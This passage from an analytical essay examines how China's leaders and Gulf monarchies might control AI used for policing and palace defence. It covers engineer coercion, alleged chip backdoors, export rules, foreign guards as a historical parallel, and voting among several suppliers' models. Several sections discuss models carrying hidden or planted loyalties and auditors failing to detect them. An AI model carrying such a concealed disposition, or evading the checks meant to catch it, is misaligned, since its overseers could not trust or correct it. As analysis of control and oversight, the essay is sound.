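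Spreading the work among many contractors gives the leadership some protection, because no single contractor can reach the whole system. It also gives many more people access to part of it.

### The Party and the gun

Mao wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The PLA still calls this principle the Party's absolute leadership. Its officers swear loyalty to the Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders and have a say in their promotion. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which gives him final authority over the armed forces.

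These arrangements haven't solved the problem of human loyalty. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, accused him and another general of undermining the chairman's authority and the Party's absolute leadership. Outsiders can't tell how much of the accusation was true, but it gives some idea of why Xi might want guards who don't form factions.

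Army publications have been more cautious about AI itself. PLA Daily argued that AI should remain a tool under human judgement and could not replace commanders, the South China Morning Post reported in 2025. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET study of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found that defence experts expected technical problems to hold back the military use of AI.

Keeping a human in charge fits the Party's system well. A commissar can report on a commander, block his promotion or sit beside him when he gives an order, and he can do the same to an officer who supervises a swarm of drones. These methods do not work on the drones themselves. A commissar could insist on approving every update to their model, but he would need to ask an engineer what an update had changed, because he could not tell from the weights.

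### The accusation against Nvidia

China's leaders have been much more willing to allege that foreign chips could be used against China. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking technology in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

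It published no circuit, code or test result to support this. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, ran a commentary demanding that Nvidia provide convincing proof of the chip's security. A social media account linked to state television then claimed that a chip such as the H20 could have a remote shutdown built into its hardware. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control.

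Beijing had a commercial motive for the accusation, because Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips and Nvidia had announced about two weeks earlier that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. But the suspicion wasn't absurd. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips, to catch smugglers. The devices were separate from the chips and could not switch them off, so they don't support the specific charge against Nvidia, but they do show that the US government was willing to tamper with such equipment on its way to a buyer.

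Neither side could easily settle the matter, because modern chips are hard to check. A cautious government might therefore reject the H20. Domestic chips can replace most of what it does at some cost, whereas an enemy's off-switch in the government's police computers could be disastrous.

### Chinese chips in late 2026

Beijing has largely acted on that reasoning, with many exceptions. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, and the Commerce Department set the conditions in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the conditions included testing by a third party in the United States to verify the chips' performance and security. The testing may reassure Washington, but a Chinese buyer who feared tampering would not want the chips tested there.

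China then held up the imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing had let ByteDance and Tencent bring in their first H200s, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping these licensed chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

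Nvidia's position had already weakened. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls. The story describes Huawei and others as overtaking Nvidia in China. Figures from the research firm IDC, which Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China* (2026) reports, suggest that Huawei had not quite done so:

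| Shipments to Chinese data centres, January to June 2026 | AI chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent in a year, while Huawei's nearly doubled. These figures measure the number of chips rather than computing power, so they understate how much China still relies on the most capable foreign chips.

That reliance is mostly in training. Exame points out that a company can develop a model on Nvidia chips and then run it on Chinese ones. A machine police force could work the same way. If the finished model ran on Huawei chips inside China, a US export ban could slow the development of a better model but could not stop the existing one from working.

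Chinese developers have made some effort to get foreign chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. According to filings reported by Bloomberg and relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens*, Moonshot rented 32 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips, apparently in China, though Moonshot disputed the filings. Leading laboratories have also used Nvidia chips in other countries, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, but in November the United States banned sales of advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely.

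Huawei's chips aren't wholly Chinese. Their production has relied on foreign manufacturing equipment, and investigators who took some apart in 2025 found memory from South Korean companies. A supplier of memory or machinery could hurt Huawei over months or years by stopping deliveries, but it would have much less chance of disabling chips already running in a police data centre.

Domestic chips protect the leadership against a sudden cutoff of foreign supplies, and probably against an American backdoor. But a Huawei engineer could still add a backdoor. Huawei's chips are no easier to check for hidden circuits than Nvidia's, though the Party has much more power over Huawei's designers.

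### How the Party controls its technology companies

The Party showed that power in its campaign against technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any previous share sale. Ma largely disappeared from public view. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July, officials removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores a few days after it had sold shares in New York.

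The Party also has people inside the companies. Its rules require a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and large technology companies have Party committees. State funds have bought small "golden shares" in some companies. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing, with the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary.

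These arrangements give officials a say in what a company does and information about its managers, but they were not designed for auditing models. A director can ask whether anyone has tampered with a model, but the company's engineers will supply the answer. If the Party secretary is one of those engineers, he might understand the answer, but then the Party has to trust him as well.

Since 2025 the authorities have paid more attention to the engineers. They first advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story that relied on unnamed sources. Officials decided whom to restrict partly by how important they were to the country, not only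 by rank or employer. Two co-founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta, could not leave China while the authorities investigated the deal.

In September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also began to need permission to go abroad, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026) describes new rules that let officials stop engineers and company founders from leaving the country.

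Russia's programmers had bargaining power in 2022 because they could leave, and China is taking that option away from its most valuable AI staff. The stated reason for the restrictions is fear that technology will leak abroad. They would also be useful to a leader who worried about sabotage, because an engineer whose family can't leave has more to lose if someone traces a hidden change to him. But the restrictions might backfire, since, as Bloomberg's report noted, ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission.

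The Party controls these people but still depends on them. In February 2025 Xi, who wanted private companies to invest and innovate, held a televised meeting with businessmen who ran them. Ma sat in the front row, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also attended.

### Easier to coerce than to audit

Coercion does give China's leaders an advantage in auditing. A foreign customer has to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to share its weights and training data, and will probably fail. Chinese officials can demand weights, training data and internal test results from DeepSeek, and can question its staff separately. They can also order Alibaba's engineers to inspect DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek's engineers to inspect Alibaba's. This is close to the fullest access that Casper and colleagues describe.

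Even with full access, auditors may miss a hidden disposition, and engineers' fear of reporting faults can make their job harder. Suppose an engineer discovers that a police model he helped to train sometimes ignores orders from Beijing. If he reports it, he loses 10 units through a ruined career and perhaps an interrogation. If he keeps quiet, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will discover the fault later, in which case he loses 40. His expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so he says nothing.

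The regime could raise the penalty for concealment above 50 or reduce an engineer's loss from reporting to below 8. Leniency would be better for honest engineers, but they would have to believe the promise, and a government that has made examples of prominent businessmen for speaking out may struggle to convince them.

Building everything at home also changes which engineers a ruler has to trust. In the earlier example, a ruler with 30 engineers ran a 3.6 per cent risk that at least two were disloyal. If he brings the model's development home and another 70 equally trustworthy people gain the same access, that risk rises to about 26 per cent. If he used a foreign developer, he would have to trust its staff too, but few people in San Francisco have a reason to help one Chinese general against another, while an engineer in Beijing may have a relative on a general's staff or a patron in his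 faction.

Strict limits on access would reduce that number, and China has enough skilled people to set up separate teams. The government could also punish a traitor whom an American company might only fire. For a leader who mainly fears the United States, the exchange is probably a good one, because it replaces a supplier that a hostile government can command with one that he commands himself.

China's leader would still struggle to find out whether his commands had worked. The Party can stop an engineer at the airport on suspicion alone, but it has to ask other engineers to learn what he did to a model.

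## Do the Gulf monarchies' AI programmes give them control over their machines?

China's leaders can at least order Chinese developers to open their records. The Gulf monarchies can do this only with models they built themselves, and they rely on American companies for the most capable AI. Their rulers may mind this dependence less than China's leaders would, because some Gulf rulers have long paid foreigners to guard them.

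### Soldiers from Colombia, police from Pakistan

In May 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the New York Times reported that Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohamed bin Zayed, had hired a company to build a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers for $529 million. The company was run by Erik Prince, who had founded the American security firm Blackwater. Many of the recruits were Colombians who had entered the United Arab Emirates posing as construction workers. According to documents the newspaper obtained, the battalion's tasks included putting down internal revolts. Former employees said Prince refused to hire Muslims because he doubted they would kill other Muslims.

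Bahrain hires foreigners as police. Its royal family is Sunni, most of its citizens are Shia, and the government keeps nearly all Shia out of the army and the security services. For decades it has recruited Sunnis from abroad, notably retired Pakistani soldiers, and has given many of them citizenship. It recruited more during the 2011 uprising, which its security forces put down with help from Saudi and Emirati forces.

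Foreigners suit a ruler partly because they can't easily replace him. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who takes over gets a payoff of 1, so if his coup has an even chance and he loses nothing by trying, the ruler must give him half the benefits of the existing order to keep him loyal. A Colombian captain who seized the palace in Abu Dhabi could not rule the country, only sell the palace to someone who could. If that were worth 0.2 to him, with the same odds, a tenth of the benefits would keep him loyal. He also has no cousin in a rival branch of the ruling family and no friends among the protesters, and he loses his job and his visa if his employer falls.

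Byzantine emperors kept a foreign guard for centuries. In 988 Basil II was fighting rebel generals and distrusted his own guardsmen, and Vladimir, the prince of Kiev, sent him about 6,000 warriors. They and their successors, mostly Scandinavians and later also Englishmen, became known as the Varangian Guard. In 1081 the general Alexios Komnenos marched on Constantinople to take the throne. His daughter Anna wrote that an adviser told him not to bother approaching the Varangians on the walls, since they treated loyalty to the emperor as an inheritance. Alexios instead bribed the commander of some German mercenaries, who let his army in. Both units were foreign and well paid, so being foreign was not enough to make a guard loyal.

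Foreign guards may also have a ruler at home. Vladimir supplied Basil with the first Varangians in return for marriage to Basil's sister. When Kievan Rus attacked Constantinople in 1043, the emperor sent Rus soldiers away from the capital before the battle, according to the chronicler John Skylitzes. Prince's battalion raised a similar difficulty, because Americans need a State Department licence to train foreign troops, and the department said it was looking into whether the project had broken the law.

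Gunitsky has since applied his argument about digital praetorians to foreign engineers. He suggests that a Gulf monarchy that rents AI from OpenAI may be hiring a digital version of the Varangians, the Byzantine emperors' foreign guard. This would lower the risk of a palace coup but expose the ruler to pressure from the United States. The ruler's exposure depends on which parts of the system he rents.

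### Who controls each layer

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies led by Abu Dhabi, has the most developed programme in the region.

| Layer | Who builds or runs it | Who could interrupt it from abroad, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Local models: Falcon, Jais, K2 | A state research centre, the company G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university | Nobody, if the weights are on Emirati computers |
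| Rented models | American developers | The developer, or Washington through it, within hours |
| Data centres | G42 and its cloud division, Core42; OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle within hours at Stargate UAE; elsewhere, whoever runs the software |
| Chips | Mostly Nvidia | Washington, over years, by stopping new sales |
| Military command software | defenseAI and other contractors | Depends on the models, cloud and chips it runs on |

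The Emirates have the most control over their local models, though each has had foreign help. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, trained a version of Falcon with 180 billion weights in 2023, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. G42 developed Jais, an Arabic and English model, with the university and the American chip company Cerebras, on a supercomputer in California. Some later versions of Jais started from a Meta model. The university and G42 built K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba. K2 Think was meant to show independence, but it could have inherited a hidden disposition from Qwen. The university later moved K2 to a base model it had trained itself.

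None of these partners can take back the weights. An interior ministry that fine-tuned Falcon on its own computers would depend on its own staff and on the people who trained the model, most of whom work a few kilometres away.

G42 is harder to classify. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, so the ruling family controls it. But Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on the board (NDTV Profit, *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). In 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off services to an Israeli defence unit. G42 had promised to divest from Huawei to clear the way for the Microsoft deal. It runs its advanced chips under compliance rules that the American government has approved, as G42 (2025) explained when it welcomed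 its first export licence.

Stargate UAE is a data centre in Abu Dhabi planned to draw one gigawatt of power, part of a campus planned to reach five. G42 is building it for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. American companies, which have to obey American orders, will therefore decide what runs there. Emirati police could seize the machines, but to run OpenAI's latest model on them they would also need its weights in a usable form.

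The Emirates have relied more on local developers for military software. Khaleej Times' *UAE push for AI sovereignty extends into defence technology* (2026) describes defenseAI, an Abu Dhabi company that had worked in secret for three years, and says more than 100 engineers built its battle management software in the UAE. Its founder, Hisham Fadel, defines sovereignty as sufficient control over data, infrastructure, software, upgrades and operational decisions, without necessarily building everything alone. Buyers could easily overlook the danger of not controlling upgrades. These are a vendor's claims, and the software is meant to help commanders make decisions, not to police Emiratis.

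### The chip rule and its deadline

Until July 2026 the Emirates needed American permission for each large purchase of advanced chips. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 replaced this with a standing permission. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) puts the country in a group of close partners and credits it with a key role in advancing American interests during the war with Iran. G42 and Core42 may buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, when the permission expires unless the department gives notice otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and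 Oracle, have the same permission for their Emirati projects with no expiry date.

Nobody outside the American government seems to know what becoming a US company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale. Washington may want a way out if chips leak to China, leverage in later talks, or a share of the company, like the one it took in Intel. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring.

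G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", meaning computing that stays under their own legal and political control. Selling G42 to an American company would defeat much of that purpose. The political scientist Andrew Leber told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the offer. American police with a warrant can demand data from an American company wherever it stores that data. They could then demand the Emirates' own secrets too, including any records of whom its machines had been watching.

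The rule places fewer restrictions on the Emirati state than on its companies. Government agencies, including the armed forces, can buy the same chips without a licence or a deadline, though their contractors and state-owned companies can't use that permission. If G42 lost its access, a ministry could probably still buy chips for its own data centre, but it would need staff able to run it. The rule also makes it easier for the government to buy goods that the United States restricts as crime-control equipment.

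The Commerce Department changed the rules again in November. The July rule already contained a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers, though Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents this as one of the November changes. The larger change affects chips that data centres already have. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a centre needs new American authorisation if it starts renting more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is about what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which is very little for a site like Stargate UAE. Exporters must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, so an Emirati operator has to be ready to show Americans that it knows who its customers are.

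If G42's permission lapsed in April, its existing chips would keep working. If a data centre's chips last five years and it replaces a fifth of them each year, twelve months without deliveries would reduce its computing by a fifth. That gradual loss would give the government time to negotiate, stockpile or shift work to the ministries' own purchases. Cutting off chip deliveries therefore puts pressure on a government more slowly than cutting off a rented model, which Anthropic's customers lost in an evening.

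### Saudi Arabia's narrower access

Saudi Arabia runs most of its programme through one company, Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs both. Humain develops ALLaM, an Arabic model. The state's data authority began that work, partly by further training a model from Meta. As with Falcon, the Saudis hold the weights, and nobody can take them back.

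Humain's access to chips is less secure. It won approval for the same number as G42 in November 2025, but the Emirates have since gained a standing status while the Saudis still rely on a licence. Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke this licence for a particular product or user. She attributes the gap partly to closer Emirati defence ties and partly to the American export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop smuggling. It isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. Washington trusts the Emirates more readily because the officer helps it monitor them, so the Gulf state with the freest access to chips has also accepted more American supervision.

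Humain has promised not to buy Huawei equipment, NDTV Profit reported, although Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Keeping a Chinese supplier in reserve would give Saudi rulers less reason to fear an American cutoff, but it might also prompt the United States to impose one.

### Half the government's work

The Emirates plan to move half of government services to AI agents within two years. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the plan on 23 April, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). Al Amir's *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years* reports that Sheikh Mohammed wrote that AI could now carry out sequences of actions "without human intervention". He also said that ministers and directors-general would be assessed on how quickly they adopted it.

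The cabinet approved a strategy on 25 November, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. By then the target had softened somewhat. The summary in *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, refers to models "supported by" AI agents across half of government operations, services and procedures. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of an Emirati finance company, thinks the government can reach 50 per cent if it counts services in which AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that full autonomy in complex matters is different because of problems with trust and accountability.

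This plan is for administration rather than policing. Its first public product, an assistant called Mira, is due in March 2027. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) says Mira will start with work permits, passports, health care and education. None of these services involves force, so an agent that provides them is not a machine enforcer.

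Processing work permits is the use of AI that comes closest to enforcement. Nearly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, and most of them need a permit to stay. An AI agent that checks whether a form is complete does clerical work. If it also decided which suspicious applicants to refuse, it would be choosing who has to leave the country, and officials would only carry out its choice. The government has not announced any such system.

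The plan shows how an ambitious government might come to depend on suppliers without deciding to. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that FedAI has 17 partners in its first group. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) names Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them, along with the local company Arabic.AI. The strategy calls for at least 90 per cent of the agent systems to run within secure government infrastructure. That would keep the data in the country, but software in a government building can still need an American company's licence, updates or engineers.

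FedAI's single gateway for all federal bodies lets security staff watch every agent in one place, but anyone who takes over the gateway may be able to stop them all. A minister judged on speed also has little reason to delay a system that its supplier can't explain.

### "All in on American tech"

Emirati officials have mostly defended this dependence as a choice. When a shipment of Nvidia's advanced chips arrived in 2026, the ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the country was "all in on American tech" and was neither hedging nor diversifying, The National reported. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy by becoming so much a part of America's computing network that no single foreign power can shut it out.

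Some evidence supports his view. The Emirates have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and their funds have put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own parts of G42, so they have reason to lobby for its chips. These ties make a cutoff expensive for Americans too, but they don't give the Gulf states control of the companies. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, no Gulf investor held as much as 5 per cent of the company.

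In June 2026 these ties did not protect Emirati customers, who lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models along with everyone else. An opinion article in Gulf News, *The real AI risk for UAE firms may be losing access*, points out that the American order sorted people by passport, not location, and that many of the people who build the country's AI hold the affected passports. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would not have helped them. The article recommends that companies rent the best models where the advantage is worth the risk, but run their core business on models they can host themselves. It also recommends that they keep the software that describes their own procedures separate from any one model, so that they can switch.

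That advice is for companies, which can tolerate a few mistakes after switching models. It suits a palace guard less well, because nobody could be sure how the replacement model would behave in a coup. A ruler would do better to use the local model from the start and accept that it is less capable.

The ambassador's policy and the article's advice can be combined, because a local model can run on American chips. Eric Leandri, who heads Aleria, a company that builds computing systems for governments, told The National that the country doesn't need sovereign AI for most of what it does, but that the remaining 30 per cent is the most critical. Aleria buys its chips from Nvidia. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the conglomerate that Aleria belongs to. Executives at the same event said that defence, drones and video surveillance were among the uses that would need local systems. If the work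 were divided this way, American companies could help to issue passports while the ruling family's own companies ran video surveillance.

Building at home would also give Sheikh Tahnoon, one of the president's brothers, great influence over the machines that guard the president. Nothing suggests that he is disloyal, but this arrangement brings back the threat from ambitious relatives that foreign guards were supposed to remove.

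### Drones over the data centres

Hosting AI systems locally exposes them to attack, as the war with Iran showed. In March 2026 strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and another in Bahrain was damaged. Services failed across the region. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahraini site because it helped provide intelligence to the American military. In September Amazon said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM.

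The strikes also raise doubts about whether AI investment brings protection. Shortly before the war, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in a Semafor article, which described the argument as untested. American data centres did not deter Iran, and by Iran's own account one of them attracted an attack. The Emirates gained standing in Washington that year, but the July rule cites their help in the war as well as their money.

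Aleria had considered building a single centre and now plans several. Spreading a system across sites protects it from missiles but gives more people access to it. If each site independently had a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in a war, a ruler with three sites would have a 0.8 per cent chance of losing them all, compared with 20 per cent for a ruler with one. But if ten technicians at each site could copy or alter the model, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance of at least one disloyal technician would rise from about 10 per cent with one site to 26 per cent with three.

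A backup abroad would be out of range. Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg that local officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. No Gulf state has such a "digital embassy" yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that this arrangement is a lot to ask of a host country, and that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs there. A ruler who moved his guards' model to such a place would have to trust another foreign government.

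### Cousins and patrons

Gunitsky's conclusion treats a palace coup and pressure from a patron as separate dangers, so that a ruler can accept more of one to get less of the other. In the Gulf they have sometimes been the same event. In August 1966 Abu Dhabi's ruling family wanted to replace Sheikh Shakhbut with his brother Zayed, the father of the present ruler. British officials told Shakhbut to go, and the Trucial Oman Scouts, a force under British officers, surrounded his palace and escorted him out. Four years later in Oman, Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father with the help of British officers serving in the sultan's army. In both cases the foreigners had no wish to rule and no relatives in the palace, but their government preferred another member of the ruling family.

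Rented machines would make this easier. Britain needed officers on the spot who would carry out the plan. A government that could order a company to suspend service would only have to tell an ambitious prince which night the guards would be switched off.

Even so, renting could be the safer choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a serious challenge engineers at home would betray the ruler 20 per cent of the time and a foreign supplier's staff 5 per cent of the time. Renting is then safer if the supplier or its government withdraws service in fewer than about 16 per cent of such challenges. The relevant rate is the one during a crisis, since a patron that is reliable in ordinary years may be much less so when the ruler is in trouble. The United States had supported Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, for three decades, but on 1 February 2011, a week after mass protests began, Barack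 Obama said publicly that a transition had to begin immediately.

Mubarak still had to manage his army himself, since Washington could press its generals but couldn't switch off their soldiers. Bahrain's Pakistani police also stayed at their posts in the spring of 2011, whatever foreign governments thought of the crackdown. Foreign guards in the past were mostly individuals who needed their wages, and their governments couldn't quickly call them home. A rented AI model is more like a regiment on loan from another king, because its supplier can withdraw it.

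The closest digital equivalent to Prince's Colombians would be foreign engineers in Abu Dhabi who maintain a local model. They would have no relatives in line to rule and could lose their visas overnight, and no other government could withdraw the model's weights. Fadel says the UAE is good at attracting such people. Its rulers have already used foreign experts for surveillance, with mixed results. For several years former American intelligence officers worked on Project Raven, a secret Emirati hacking operation that spied on dissidents and foreign governments. One of them, Lori Stroud, quit after she found that it was also targeting Americans, and she described it to Reuters in 2019. In 2021 three of her former colleagues agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle American charges that included providing such services to a foreign government without a licence.

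## Would rival suppliers, open models or automated engineering end the dependence?

A ruler who can't check his engineers or do without suppliers might try to depend less on each one. He could buy from several rival companies, run a model that anyone can download, choose machines simple enough for an ordinary programmer to inspect, have a person approve every use of force, or let AI do the engineers' work. Each option would spare him from trusting some people but make him rely more on others.

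### What rival armies did for rulers

Political scientists call the use of rival forces, such as Saddam's and Asad's second armies, counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018) studied it in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on many countries' security forces and 16 case studies. She found that coup attempts against rulers who counterbalanced were less likely to succeed, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist, and less because the rival forces were hard to coordinate. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

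In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview about her later book, De Bruin explains that a rival force can anger the army and make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, also found that states with more of these forces were significantly more likely to face civil conflict. He suggests that some leaders don't mind an insurgency and may even benefit from one.

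Two fleets of drones running different companies' models would not behave quite like two rival armies. Officers of a presidential guard may resist a coup because they expect to lose their jobs if the army takes over. A drone has no job to lose, so it will resist only if its training makes it. The companies have a motive to resist, since the winner might cancel their contracts, but their staff may be thousands of kilometres away.

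A second drone fleet might cause resentment in the human army, though not in the first fleet. A ruler's first machine guard would be a new security force in De Bruin's sense, and her finding suggests that he would be in more danger in the year after he creates it.

### Three models and a vote

Several models could also control a single fleet by voting. Suppose three companies each supply a model, and the drones do whatever at least two models choose. Each model has a 0.05 probability of being disloyal, independently of the others. The probability that at least two are disloyal is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single model. The actual danger is a little lower, because two disloyal models might be loyal to different people and rarely vote together.

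A majority vote among the three models gives the ruler reasonable protection both against drones that fail to defend him and against drones that attack him. If all three models had to agree before the drones fired, one disloyal model could keep them idle while plotters entered the palace. If any one model could order them to fire, a disloyal one could turn them on him. The chance that at least one of the three is disloyal is about 14 per cent, so he would run that risk under either rule.

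In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent providers. They want to protect constitutional government, but the same measure would also serve an autocrat, because when models decide by vote, the loyalty most of them share prevails. Three models trained to uphold the law can outvote one that secretly serves a general, and three trained to obey a ruler could outvote one whose developer had secretly taught it to spare protesters.

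A democracy has an advantage in using this measure. Its legislators, courts and journalists can investigate whether the suppliers are really separate, and a company that objects to an order can say so publicly. An autocrat would have to find three capable companies willing to build machines that obey one man, and take their word that they had not shared anything important.

Sharing a base model can remove most of the gain. Suppose each model still has a 5 per cent chance of being disloyal, but 2 percentage points of that risk come from a base model that all three companies started from. The risk of a disloyal majority is then about 2.3 per cent, three times the earlier figure. If the whole 5 per cent comes from the base model, three models are no safer than one.

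The companies might share training data instead. Two developers that trained on a third company's answers could both pick up the same tendency. The companies could also share staff, because one integrator would probably connect all three models to the drones and write the program that counts the votes. If the integrator's team had a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, the total risk would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent, most of it from that team. The counting program is at least ordinary code, so the ruler's own programmers could read it.

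### How independent are rival models?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on another set of questions, between models with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A ruler who buys the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than he expects.

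Different company names can also mislead a buyer about how independent two models are. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

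Voting can still help when errors overlap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to authorise a missile launch. This time AI agents, using models from several companies, wrote 69 versions in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed a first round of 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

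Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. If the failures had been independent, though, the average trio would have failed on less than one input in the million.

These faults were accidental, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared ones to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A ruler's instructions would be most ambiguous in a crisis like that of August 1991, when the vice-president announced that he was acting president. Three models from three companies might all obey the wrong man, even if none had a planted loyalty. A loyalty planted by one company's engineers would be less likely to appear in another company's model, so the vote should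 protect a ruler better against traitors than against a misunderstanding that all the models share.

### Three suppliers under one government

Rival companies may also answer to the same government. Gupta (2026) argues in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that using several suppliers reduces a state's reliance on any one of them but blurs accountability, because all the leading developers are in one or two jurisdictions. If a ruler had bought his three models from three American companies, the US government could withdraw all of them with a single order.

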